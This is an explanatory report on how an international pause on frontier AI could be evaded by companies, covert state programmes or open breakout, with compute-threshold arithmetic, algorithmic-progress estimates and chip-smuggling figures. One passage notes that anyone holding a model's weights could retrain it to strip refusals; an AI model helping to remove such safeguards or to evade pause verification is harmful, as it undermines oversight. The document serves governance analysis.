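# How an AI pause could be evaded: private evasion, covert state programmes and overt breakout

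## What an AI pause forbids and the three ways to defeat it

An AI pause is an agreement between states to stop or cap the development of more capable general AI for a time. Its advocates want time to research how to control such systems and for governments to prepare for their effects. Many fear that people could lose control of superintelligence, AI that is far better than humans at every mental task, and that human extinction could follow. Rival governments would not trust each other to comply, so proposals for a pause combine limits with inspections, as nuclear arms-control treaties do.

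No such agreement is in force as of December 2026. In September, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) reported that leaders of several AI companies had called for slower development, that President Trump had indicated no interest, and that Beijing had rejected the idea.

### Why the proposals act on chips

Developers train a modern AI model by using chips to adjust billions of numerical parameters, known as weights, until the model's output fits a large body of data. The model's capability depends mainly on the amount of computing and the quality of the algorithms. A treaty could in principle cap capability itself. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would prefer that, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able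 to do before it is trained. They settle for a limit on computing, a proxy that a treaty can specify as a number.

This proxy is enforceable because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each and come from a very narrow supply chain. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the lithography machines that print their finest circuits, and only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory the chips need (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). Inspectors at a small number of factories could therefore track nearly every new AI chip from the day it is made. Koopmanschap and Barten find that proposed agreements on frontier AI largely rely on controlling this hardware.

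Ideas are harder to track than chips. A better training method can leave a laboratory in one person's memory, and nobody can count the copies. Better methods also reduce the need for chips. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computing needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year, so a limit on chips alone would have to tighten at the same pace to keep its effect. Their draft therefore also bans much research on AI methods. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, and they would check on these people through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence gathering. These checks provide less reliable evidence than a count of serial numbers. This weakness affects the detection of every form of evasion, since a violator with a more efficient method has fewer chips to hide.

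### Compute, FLOP and declared chips

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train or run AI. The unit of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. A training run is measured by its total FLOP, such as 10<sup>24</sup> (a one followed by 24 zeros), and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. To add up chips of different makes, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. Scher and colleagues define one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion operations per second in a standard 16-bit number format. A compute threshold is the amount of compute above which an agreement bans a training run or a cluster of chips, or requires it to be monitored.

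Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster would complete a training run of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in 7.3 days and one of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in two years. They assume that it uses a coarser 8-bit format, which roughly doubles its speed, and runs at half its theoretical capacity. A thousand H100s at the same efficiency would need about twelve days for the larger run. A limit on cluster size therefore works by making a forbidden run very slow for anyone who stays below the limit.

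Suppose a company owns those thousand chips in one data centre and a separate set of sixteen in an office across town. The thousand become declared compute when the company reports them to the agreement's inspectors. The sixteen are exactly at the limit that Scher and colleagues propose, so the company may leave them undeclared. Undeclared compute can therefore be lawful, but concealing a larger cluster or using small ones for prohibited training is an offence.

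### Two proposals

Two recent proposals both rely on chips but differ in almost everything else. The stricter is a draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. It would create a coalition led by the United States and China, with a technical body to run inspections. The parties would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, about a third of the 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that the MIRI researchers place near the state of the art in August 2025. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would remain legal under supervision. The developer would have to submit its code and data beforehand, use only approved techniques, and wait for written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on the site. Smaller runs would need no permission.

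A lower limit, 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, applies to post-training, the further training of a model that already exists. The MIRI researchers count between 50 and 100 models that had already been trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP as of mid-2025. Many of these have openly released weights, which no treaty can recall, so the draft's limit is meant to stop people from improving them substantially. The cluster limit does much less to enforce this rule than it does to enforce the main one, because sixteen H100s could finish 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of post-training in about ten weeks, by the arithmetic above.

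Each state would also have to keep a register of AI chips. Within 120 days of the agreement's start, it would have to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents on its territory, move it into a declared facility where necessary, and report the chips' location, type, quantity and serial numbers. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. Monitoring of new chips would begin at the fab, the factory that makes them. The agreement could last for decades. Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of, say, five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they doubt it would be long enough to solve the problem of controlling superintelligence.

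*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, instead recommends a plan in the form of a year-by-year scenario. The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The plan's goal is to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The United States and China would reach a deal in 2029, pause at the level of top human experts in 2035, and restart in 2040 (Gan, 2026, *Agreements Have a Clock*).

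AI development continues until 2035. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains how this would work in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing ones, and bring both into licensed data centres that the other side's auditors may inspect. The project's forecasters expect this to locate 98.5% of existing chips. Companies keep training and selling models inside the licensed sites, under a capability limit that the two countries raise together. During the pause, models at the level of top experts would work on making their successors safe.

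Under this system, each country would regulate its own companies while the others verified the result, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Kokotajlo. There would be no world regulator. The first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the price of each new data centre. The plan's own estimate is a 5 to 20% chance that it, or something like it, will happen.

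Alexander gives several reasons for not pausing earlier or for longer. Treaties between rivals tend to break down, and chips and algorithms improve until small facilities are enough for dangerous work. The 1.5% of chips that the search misses also become more dangerous each year they run. The MIRI researchers share the last two worries but conclude that development should stop at once, while models are still weak, and that research should be restricted so that small facilities stay harmless.

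Under the MIRI draft, a hidden project would have no competition because everyone else has stopped, but it would start from models of roughly the 2025 generation, a long way from superintelligence. Under Plan A, it would start much closer, but until 2035 it would also have to outrun lawful projects that hold almost all the world's chips. Rodriguez and Cox report that the plan's authors think a project on smuggled chips could not keep up. That protection weakens once the lawful projects stop. Gan, an economist who models a pause between a leading and a following country, shows that if compute keeps growing while capability stands still, a secret advance takes less time to reach the frozen frontier with each month that passes.

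### Three routes

Researchers have divided the problem of violations in several ways. Koopmanschap and Barten sort it by the inspectors' tasks: stopping the misuse of monitored chips, steering new chips into monitored sites, and finding chips that remain hidden. Scher and colleagues separate covert from overt violations and single out two dangerous actors, countries outside the agreement and secret state-backed projects inside it. This section sorts violations by who commits them and how openly, which is a useful way to order the problem because a violator's relationship to its own government determines which countermeasures can work.

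| | Private evasion | Covert state programme | Overt breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | A company, group or individual acting against the will of its state | A state that claims to comply, or a project under its protection | A state that openly abandons the agreement |
| Secrecy | From its own government and from foreign inspectors | From foreign inspectors and intelligence services | None, once the state has acted |
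| Source of chips | Small lawful holdings, illegal purchases, misuse of declared chips | Chips missing from the declaration, diverted production, smuggling | Declared data centres on its territory, then new production |
| Scale | Smallest | Larger, though a small share of the country's chips | Up to everything the country has |
| Speed | Slow | Slow to moderate | Fast |
| Success | A forbidden model exists before the police find the site | Other states learn of the project too late to answer it | The state reaches a decisive capability before others can stop it |

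A private violator must evade its own government, which, according to Scher and colleagues, can require owners to report their clusters, search chip distributors' sales records, interview technicians who build data centres, and send the police. The MIRI researchers see a risk that private citizens could assemble an illegal cluster from unaccounted-for chips. Their draft requires only reasonable efforts from states to prevent this, because they expect few such chips to remain once every larger cluster is registered. A private violator also has to achieve less than a state does, because it needs no lead over anyone, and if it publishes the weights of a forbidden model, no later raid can retrieve them. Whether it could train anything dangerous with so few chips depends on how far algorithms improve.

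When the state itself is the violator, it controls most of those tools. The officials who would search the sales records have a reason to falsify them. Scher and colleagues concede that moving chips into declared sites may give too little assurance if a country purposely undermines its own search. For that case they rely on foreign intelligence and on challenge inspections, which are visits to a suspected site at another party's request. Much of the literature on verification addresses this kind of violator. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart name motivated and well-resourced state actors as the main threat in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

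Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025 in breach of American export controls. China had never agreed to those controls, so the figure is an imperfect guide to what a state could import under an agreement that it had signed and that its rivals were jointly policing. But it shows that a market for diverted chips already exists, and that this market handles far more than the sixteen chips an individual might keep in an office.

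In an overt breakout, a state expels the inspectors and uses its declared data centres for forbidden training, so it needs no hidden chips. Better detection would not help, because the violation is already in the open, and Scher and colleagues say that their methods for finding covert violations do not prevent overt ones. The important measure is breakout time, which is how long the violator needs to get from its permitted position to a dangerous capability. The MIRI researchers acknowledge that this time could be short under their own draft, which leaves existing chips intact so that people can keep using existing AI. If the parties dismantled the chips and the factories instead, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. The researchers accept the shorter time because they are optimistic that strong verification and the political will to enforce the rules would be enough.

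A breakout's success depends on timing. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), an analysis of enforcement devices built into chips, considers the possibility that even a short breach at large scale could bring a decisive strategic advantage before other states could respond. It also notes that a state might gamble on this and cause a catastrophe instead. A violator can therefore fail to achieve its own aim and still defeat the purpose of the pause. This is true of all three routes if the MIRI researchers are right that superintelligence would threaten everyone, whoever built it.

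Some writers use "breakout" more broadly. Scher and colleagues use it for any attempt to create superintelligence before others can stop it, and Gan applies it to a secret advance. The narrower sense, open abandonment of the pause followed by a rapid build-up, separates cases where other states know what is happening and have to decide what to do from cases where they do not know, which call for a different response.

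### Cases on the border

If a government tolerates a company training a forbidden model, the company belongs with the covert state programmes, even though it is formally a private actor. Under the MIRI draft, a state promises both to refrain from such training and not to permit it on its territory, so the state is in breach too. In practice, the company also resembles a state programme in that it does not have to fear the police.

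Tolerance is hard to tell from incompetence, because an underfunded regulator and a complicit one may look the same from abroad for a long time. The draft offers a test by requiring a state that discovers a run above the limits to report and halt it. If foreign inspectors pass on a specific tip and the government opens the building to them, the case was private evasion. If the government delays, denies access or warns the company, the other parties have good reason to treat it as a state programme, whatever its origin. The same test works for a military or intelligence agency that acts without the knowledge of its political leaders. Such an agency can use state money and state secrecy from the beginning, so its project resembles a state programme until the leaders find out and have to choose whether to report and halt it.

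Lawful withdrawal is a borderline case of overt breakout. Arms-control treaties commonly let a party leave after a period of notice, and some require it to name the extraordinary events that led it to leave. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months' notice for an AI agreement, partly because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. A state that gives notice, waits and then builds has broken no rule, but other states face much the same build-up as after a sudden exit, with a few months' more warning. They may also dispute that the exit was lawful. Finke notes, for example, that the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate. Both kinds of exit count as overt breakout in estimates of how fast a state could move. The notice period gives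 other states more time to respond only if the departing state keeps within the limits until the period ends.

A state that never joined the agreement fits best under overt breakout, because inspectors have no right of entry and other states have to rely on export controls, sanctions or force. Unlike a state that breaks out, it has no agreement to abandon and no declared data centres to convert.

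A secret programme is hardest to classify when its government decides to carry on in the open after foreign intelligence has found it, because it starts as a covert state programme and ends as an overt breakout. The government was limited to the chips it could hide, but after discovery it can add every declared data centre in the country. It also has whatever models and experience the secret work has produced, so its breakout time is shorter than that of a state that complied until the day it left. The other states' response window, the time they have to act before the violation becomes decisive, starts at discovery and may be shrinking from the first day. Confronting the government with the evidence might persuade it to shut the programme down, or it might set off the breakout.

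## How much computing power a violation takes

### Where the proposals draw the line

The number of chips a violator needs depends first on where an agreement sets its limit, and published proposals differ by a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues propose the lowest limit, a ban on training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP as an example of an initial ceiling. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) would allow training up to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP under a treaty to prevent superintelligence for two decades. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) sets the same limit as part of a plan to prevent AI that is autonomous, general and smarter than humans.

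Most of these proposals also limit processing speed. The table uses figures that Koopmanschap and Barten collected, with speeds converted at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second for each H100. "Supervised" means that the activity needs monitoring or a licence.

| Proposal | Training banned above | Training supervised above | Speed banned above | Speed supervised above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | None | 16 H100s |
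| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | None | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s (10,000 H100s) | 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s (100 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s (100,000 H100s) | 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s (1,000 H100s) |

The second row needs some caution. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP as a level that triggers closer scrutiny and give 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second as a similar example for clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten list 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP as a strict limit and leave out the cluster figure.

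Nobody knows how much computing a dangerous model would take. Researchers can estimate from a model's training compute how accurately it will predict text, as long as algorithms and data stay the same, but they have no reliable way to forecast its practical abilities from that accuracy. In a post explaining the draft's thresholds, MIRI's researchers therefore call their limit a gamble. In 2025 they judged that the leading models were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense but might be close, and they set the limit far below the compute used to train those models.

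The agreement's computing thresholds rest on two uncertain assumptions. The first is that 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is too little to train superintelligence with the algorithms and data that exist when the agreement starts. The second is that 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the level below which nobody checks a developer's code, will remain too little even if people secretly improve the algorithms afterwards.

Al Ramiah and colleagues start from the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, which imposes extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. They expect any fixed threshold to go out of date, so they would have an expert panel revise it. The panel would test models on a broad set of tasks and adjust the threshold when a model matched earlier performance with less compute.

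A limit of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP is about fifteen times Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. Miotti and Aguirre would let developers go well beyond GPT-5's scale under licence, which makes sense only if unacceptable danger begins at a higher scale. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and at that pace a developer would get from GPT-5's level to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in only about 20 months.

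Higher limits are easier to enforce. MIRI's researchers note that a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP on 1,000. They give ease of enforcement little weight and concede that inspectors probably cannot reliably monitor clusters of 16 H100s. One reader of their post thought that 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, about 27 hours of work for a single H100, might be enough for superintelligence, and concluded that no plan should depend on enforcing a limit that low. Negotiators could also choose a limit by deciding how much breakout time it should leave.

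### From FLOP to chips and days

Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a reasonable assumption for an H100 is 40% utilisation, or 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second. The length of a run in seconds is its total FLOP divided by the product of this rate and the number of chips.

Sixteen H100s deliver 6.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations per second, so they take about five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Ten thousand H100s take about three days.

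| Cluster | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years |
| 100 H100s | 9.5 months | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |

The MIRI researchers assume a faster number format and higher utilisation to get their figure of two years for sixteen H100s. They call these settings realistic but optimistic. A skilled violator might achieve them, so the times in the table are closer to a cautious estimate than to a minimum.

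Limits on speed can constrain developers more than limits on total compute. Under Miotti's plan, a cluster at the maximum legal speed of 10,000 H100s would take eight years to reach the legal maximum of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, so a developer would run into the speed limit first. A violator who ignored both limits would need a very large data centre, with about 100,000 H100s, to finish the same run within a year. Breaking the MIRI limit within a year would take only about 80 chips, at a site that inspectors would find much harder to detect.

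A model trained with more compute than a limit allows is not necessarily dangerous. The MIRI researchers judged that the dozens of models already above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 2025 were not yet dangerous. The important quantity for a violator is the compute needed to produce a dangerous capability, and that amount falls as methods improve.

### Why the amount falls

Developers get more from the same chips by improving a model's design, training method or training data. Researchers measure this gain as the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. The threefold rate that Scher and colleagues cite comes from a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues.

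More recent estimates of algorithmic progress are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many models on a single capability scale and finds that capability rises by 0.168 points each time training compute is multiplied by e (about 2.7). Among frontier models, better algorithms add about 0.297 points a year at constant compute. A year of algorithmic progress is therefore worth as much as multiplying compute by e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about six. A second calculation, which follows only the most efficient models, gives a factor of nine, with a range from three to forty. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates from three to sixty.

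These rates compound quickly. Suppose that a dangerous model takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP on the day a pause begins:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Reduction after five years | FLOP then needed | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 7.6-fold | 1.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 8 months |
| 3 times | 243-fold | 4.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 1 week |
| 6 times | 7,776-fold | 1.3 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 6 hours |

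At a threefold gain per year, the requirement drops below the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP after a little more than four years. At 50% per year, it does so after about eleven. Anyone could then train the model without having to register the cluster or get permission for the run. Lowering the thresholds would delay this but extend inspections to ever smaller machines. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

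Historical rates of algorithmic progress may overstate what a small violator would gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to the replacement of an older type of neural network with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and to a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes save a larger share of compute in larger runs. Part of the apparent yearly progress may therefore reflect the roughly fourfold yearly growth in training compute, and an agreement that capped compute would slow that part. This conclusion relies on extrapolating from smaller experiments.

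Average rates of progress also hide sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute requirement 7.2-fold, as much as nearly two years of ordinary progress would. Inspectors could anticipate steady progress and tighten the limits in time, but a jump might give them little warning. The researchers expect that much better methods exist, since people learn from far less data than current models do. A completely different approach to AI might not need specialised chips.

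### Restricting research

How much a limit on chips would slow research depends on how much computing power experiments need. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 improvements that the developers of two leading open models used in pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, and estimates the computing power used in the original experiments behind each one. A cap of eight H100s would still have allowed about half of these experiments. Nine of the improvements needed almost no computation, because they did the same calculation more efficiently and could be confirmed without a full training run.

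The estimates leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the real work used more computing power than the papers report. But researchers with few chips would probably learn to use them more carefully. The requirements are also rising, and if they keep growing at the same rate, the median improvement in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s, and the median among those that need substantial training will take about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Limits at that level might slow research, but Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow it dramatically.

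The MIRI draft therefore restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across many scattered sites, more efficient AI chips and better ways of making them. A technical body would sort this work into controlled research, which governments would monitor, and prohibited research, which nobody would be allowed to conduct, fund, teach or publish. Work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis would remain unrestricted. Inspectors would accept only techniques on an approved list in supervised training runs, so a developer could not use a newly discovered method in those runs without revealing it.

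Each country would need an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and penalises violations. American and Chinese officials could interview scientists, track their job changes and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier work. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge. Scher and colleagues cite a precedent from 1994, when governments set up a centre to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work.

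Tracking people is the easier part of enforcing a research ban. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, see no technical obstacle to it, but they expect defining the banned research and monitoring researchers' computers to take significant effort. A ban also works better against some violators than others. Most scientists want legal, paid work, and a state that secretly recruited dozens of well-known ones might give itself away. A few people pursuing an unusual idea on ordinary hardware would be much harder to notice. Scientists could also move to a country that refuses to cooperate. A government that keeps foreigners out of its military data centres is likely to keep them out of its classified laboratories too.

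AI that can do AI research would weaken these measures further, since interviews and employment records cover only people. In 2025, MIRI's researchers cited anecdotal reports that AI was already speeding up development inside AI companies. Developers could train their models to refuse such work, but someone who had the weights and could retrain them could remove the refusals. Barnett nevertheless thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. He classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, so a late restriction could not undo the progress already made.

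### How long a run can usefully last

A violator with few chips can compensate by training for longer, but only to a point. Chips and methods improve and budgets grow during a long run, so a project that starts later with better equipment may overtake it. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues turned this into a formula in 2022, and *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) applies it to a pause.

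Suppose that a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date and cannot change its chips, methods or budget once training begins. Starting *T* years before the date gives it *T* years of computing. It also means starting with resources that are worse by a factor of e<sup>−gT</sup>, where *g* is the combined growth rate of everything that is improving. The useful computing is therefore proportional to

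*T* × e<sup>−gT</sup>.

For small *T*, extra time helps more than the older resources hurt. The balance tips where the slope of this expression, e<sup>−gT</sup>(1 − *gT*), equals zero, which happens at *T* = 1/*g*. Splitting *g* into hardware, software and investment gives

*T* = 1 / (*g*<sub>H</sub> + *g*<sub>S</sub> + *g*<sub>I</sub>).

Each rate is the natural logarithm of a yearly growth factor. Tripling every year, for example, gives ln 3 = 1.099.

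| | Today: yearly factor | Today: rate | Under a pause: yearly factor | Under a pause: rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware (performance per dollar) | 1.37 | 0.315 | 1.06 | 0.058 |
| Software (training efficiency) | 3 | 1.099 | 1.5 | 0.405 |
| Investment (spending on a leading model) | 3.5 | 1.253 | 1.03 | 0.030 |
| Sum | | 2.67 | | 0.493 |
| Longest worthwhile run | | 4.5 months | | 740 days |

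Rahman chose the rates for a pause after corresponding with Scher and colleagues. Their draft is meant to stop progress in algorithms and chips completely, but he considers a partial slowdown more realistic. The rate of 50% a year for software is therefore an assumption about how well the research restrictions would work, and the result depends mostly on it. If hardware and investment slowed as in the table, the longest worthwhile run would be about ten months if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, and more than eleven years if they stopped improving.

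A successful pause therefore makes a slow training run more worthwhile for a violator. At 40% utilisation, a violator needs about 210 H100s to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 4.5 months but only about 40 to reach it in 740 days. The research restrictions keep the required FLOP from falling, but they also remove the main reason to finish quickly.

The risk of discovery favours shorter runs, because a longer run gives whistleblowers, inspectors and intelligence agencies more time to find it. But a shorter run needs more chips, more money and usually more sites. Rahman expects that some violators, including those training the most capable models, would still choose runs close to the limit. The formula gives the longest run that would be useful to them, but does not predict how long they could stay hidden.

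### What a violator need not build

All these figures describe training from scratch, which a violator can skip because many developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Meta trained one such model, Llama 3.1-405B, with 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, 38 times the limit in the MIRI draft. Sixteen H100s would need about 190 years to repeat that training run.

A trained model is easy to copy. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, according to Barnett, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Once people have copied a model, no government can prove to another that every copy is gone. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a single cluster of a few chips can run it. The MIRI draft allows people to keep using existing models, on the grounds that those models are not dangerous enough to justify controls on everyone who runs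 them.

The violator then has to improve a downloaded model through post-training, which has generally used far less computing than pre-training. Developers use post-training to teach a model to follow instructions, reason through problems at length or work as an agent. The MIRI draft's post-training limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP is less than 0.3% of the computing Meta used to train Llama 3.1-405B. Sixteen H100s at 40% utilisation would reach that limit in about six months.

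How much capability a violator could add with that amount is uncertain. Barnett's list of 36 improvements excludes post-training, and he notes that developers have been putting more into it, so this stage may not always take so little computing power. Scher and colleagues worry, conversely, that someone could find a way to get much more from a small amount of post-training or from running a model for longer. Either discovery would help a violator who already has a strong model more than one who has to train a model from scratch.

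Aguirre addresses a related shortcut called distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. He would count the computing power used to train the larger model towards the smaller model's total. This would close a loophole for companies that report honestly, but it would not raise the number of chips a secret project needs.

The longer governments delay a pause, the better the model a violator could start from. In late 2025, MIRI's researchers described two downloadable models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, as near the frontier. A violator could build on the best downloadable model released before the pause began, and the agreement could restrict only what the violator added to it.

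## Where undeclared chips come from and how chips are tracked

A company defying its government or a government violating a pause agreement needs chips that inspectors do not know about. Either can fail to declare chips it already owns when the agreement begins, or divert chips from lawful trade afterwards. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a plant able to produce frontier AI chips is too large and complex to build covertly, so secret production is unlikely for now.

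### The existing stock

Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, a figure Koopmanschap and Barten use. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to the company that owns them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming a company, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these too, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the size of any hidden cluster.

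Knowing a chip's owner does not tell an inspector where the chip is. A large cloud company may run data centres in several countries, rent space in other companies' buildings, or move older chips between sites. Epoch AI has separately catalogued large data centres from permits, company documents and satellite images, but the sites it has identified hold only 15% of the world's frontier chips. This public research therefore identifies the owners of more than 12 million chips but not the buildings that hold them. This is partly because the catalogue covers only facilities that are large and visible enough to verify from public sources. A government could close much of the gap by asking owners where their chips are, but it would have to rely on them to answer accurately.

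Epoch AI cites Bloomberg reporting that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by late 2025, while Nvidia's survey of Megaspeed's sites found servers equivalent to about 86,000. The location of the other 50,000 was unknown. Nobody has proved that they went to China, and Epoch AI's calculations allow for the possibility that none did.

Plan A's forecasters expect an official search to do much better and locate 98.5% of existing chips. Alexander's reasoning in *Introducing Plan A* is that most chips sit in giant data centres that use entire power plants' worth of electricity, and that investigators could trace the rest to their final locations through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo says that about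 99% of the computing power useful for AI progress would be in large data centres, though he calls the estimate of the remaining 1% a bit uncertain.

These figures are compatible with Epoch AI's 78%. Epoch AI had no legal powers and counted the chips whose owner it could name. Plan A's figure is a forecast of what two cooperating governments could physically find around 2029, with the power to demand sales records and enter buildings. It depends on chips staying concentrated in large sites and on sales records leading to where a chip actually runs.

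Those records are least reliable for smuggled chips. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggling supplied roughly a third of China's AI computing power up to the end of 2025. If that share still held when a search began, investigators would have to find more than 95% of the smuggled chips to reach 98.5% overall, even if they found every other chip in the country. The share may well fall by 2029 as lawful production grows. Chips smuggled past American customs are not necessarily hidden from Chinese officials, who could find them through electricity records and inspections like any other chips, but might not declare them.

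A violator's capability depends on how many chips it has, and growth in the total lowers the percentage missing without lowering the number missing. One per cent of the 20.2 million is about 200,000. Plan A could tolerate that many missing chips for some years because the lawful projects would have far more. Under the MIRI draft, about 80 H100s could complete a forbidden run within a year, so 200,000 H100s would be enough for 2,500 such runs. A search that missed 1 per cent of chips could therefore be adequate for Plan A but badly inadequate for the MIRI draft.

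### How many chips have leaked from lawful trade

The best evidence of how many chips can leave lawful trade comes from smuggling despite American export controls. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. The median is about 3% of the world's stock and comparable to what xAI, a leading American developer, had at the time. The estimate excludes computing power that Chinese customers rent from data centres abroad, which American rules generally permit.

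Every smuggled chip has to leave the lawful supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total from both ends. On the export side, it added up the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this sum to account for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter of all diverted computing power had been detected, with a plausible range of 10 to 80%. This gave a median estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

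On the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each one handles. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then added an allowance for buyers who don't use resellers, which brought the median to 700,000. Epoch AI combined this result with its export-side estimate, giving more weight to the export side, where indictments specify quantities.

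The fact that the two medians are similar supports them less than it may appear to, because both calculations have wide ranges and share some cases. Two cases also account for about nine-tenths of the alleged diversions: Megaspeed and an indictment of employees at Supermicro, an American server maker. Prosecutors accuse the employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. They explicitly trace only $510 million worth of servers to China, though they allege that most of the servers a front company ordered for the scheme went there.

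The assumed detection rate matters even more. Epoch AI based it partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, and acknowledges that it cannot tell from the evidence whether the true rate is closer to 10% or 80%. Averaging the two calculations also narrowed the final range, so the real uncertainty may be larger than the published interval.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. CNAS simulated small purchases through shell companies and larger ones through cloud companies acting as fronts. It also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS warned that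 this information was patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch AI later estimated 169,000 chips for 2024 and 280,000 for 2025. Its estimate of their total computing power tripled between the two years, because smugglers were moving newer and faster models.

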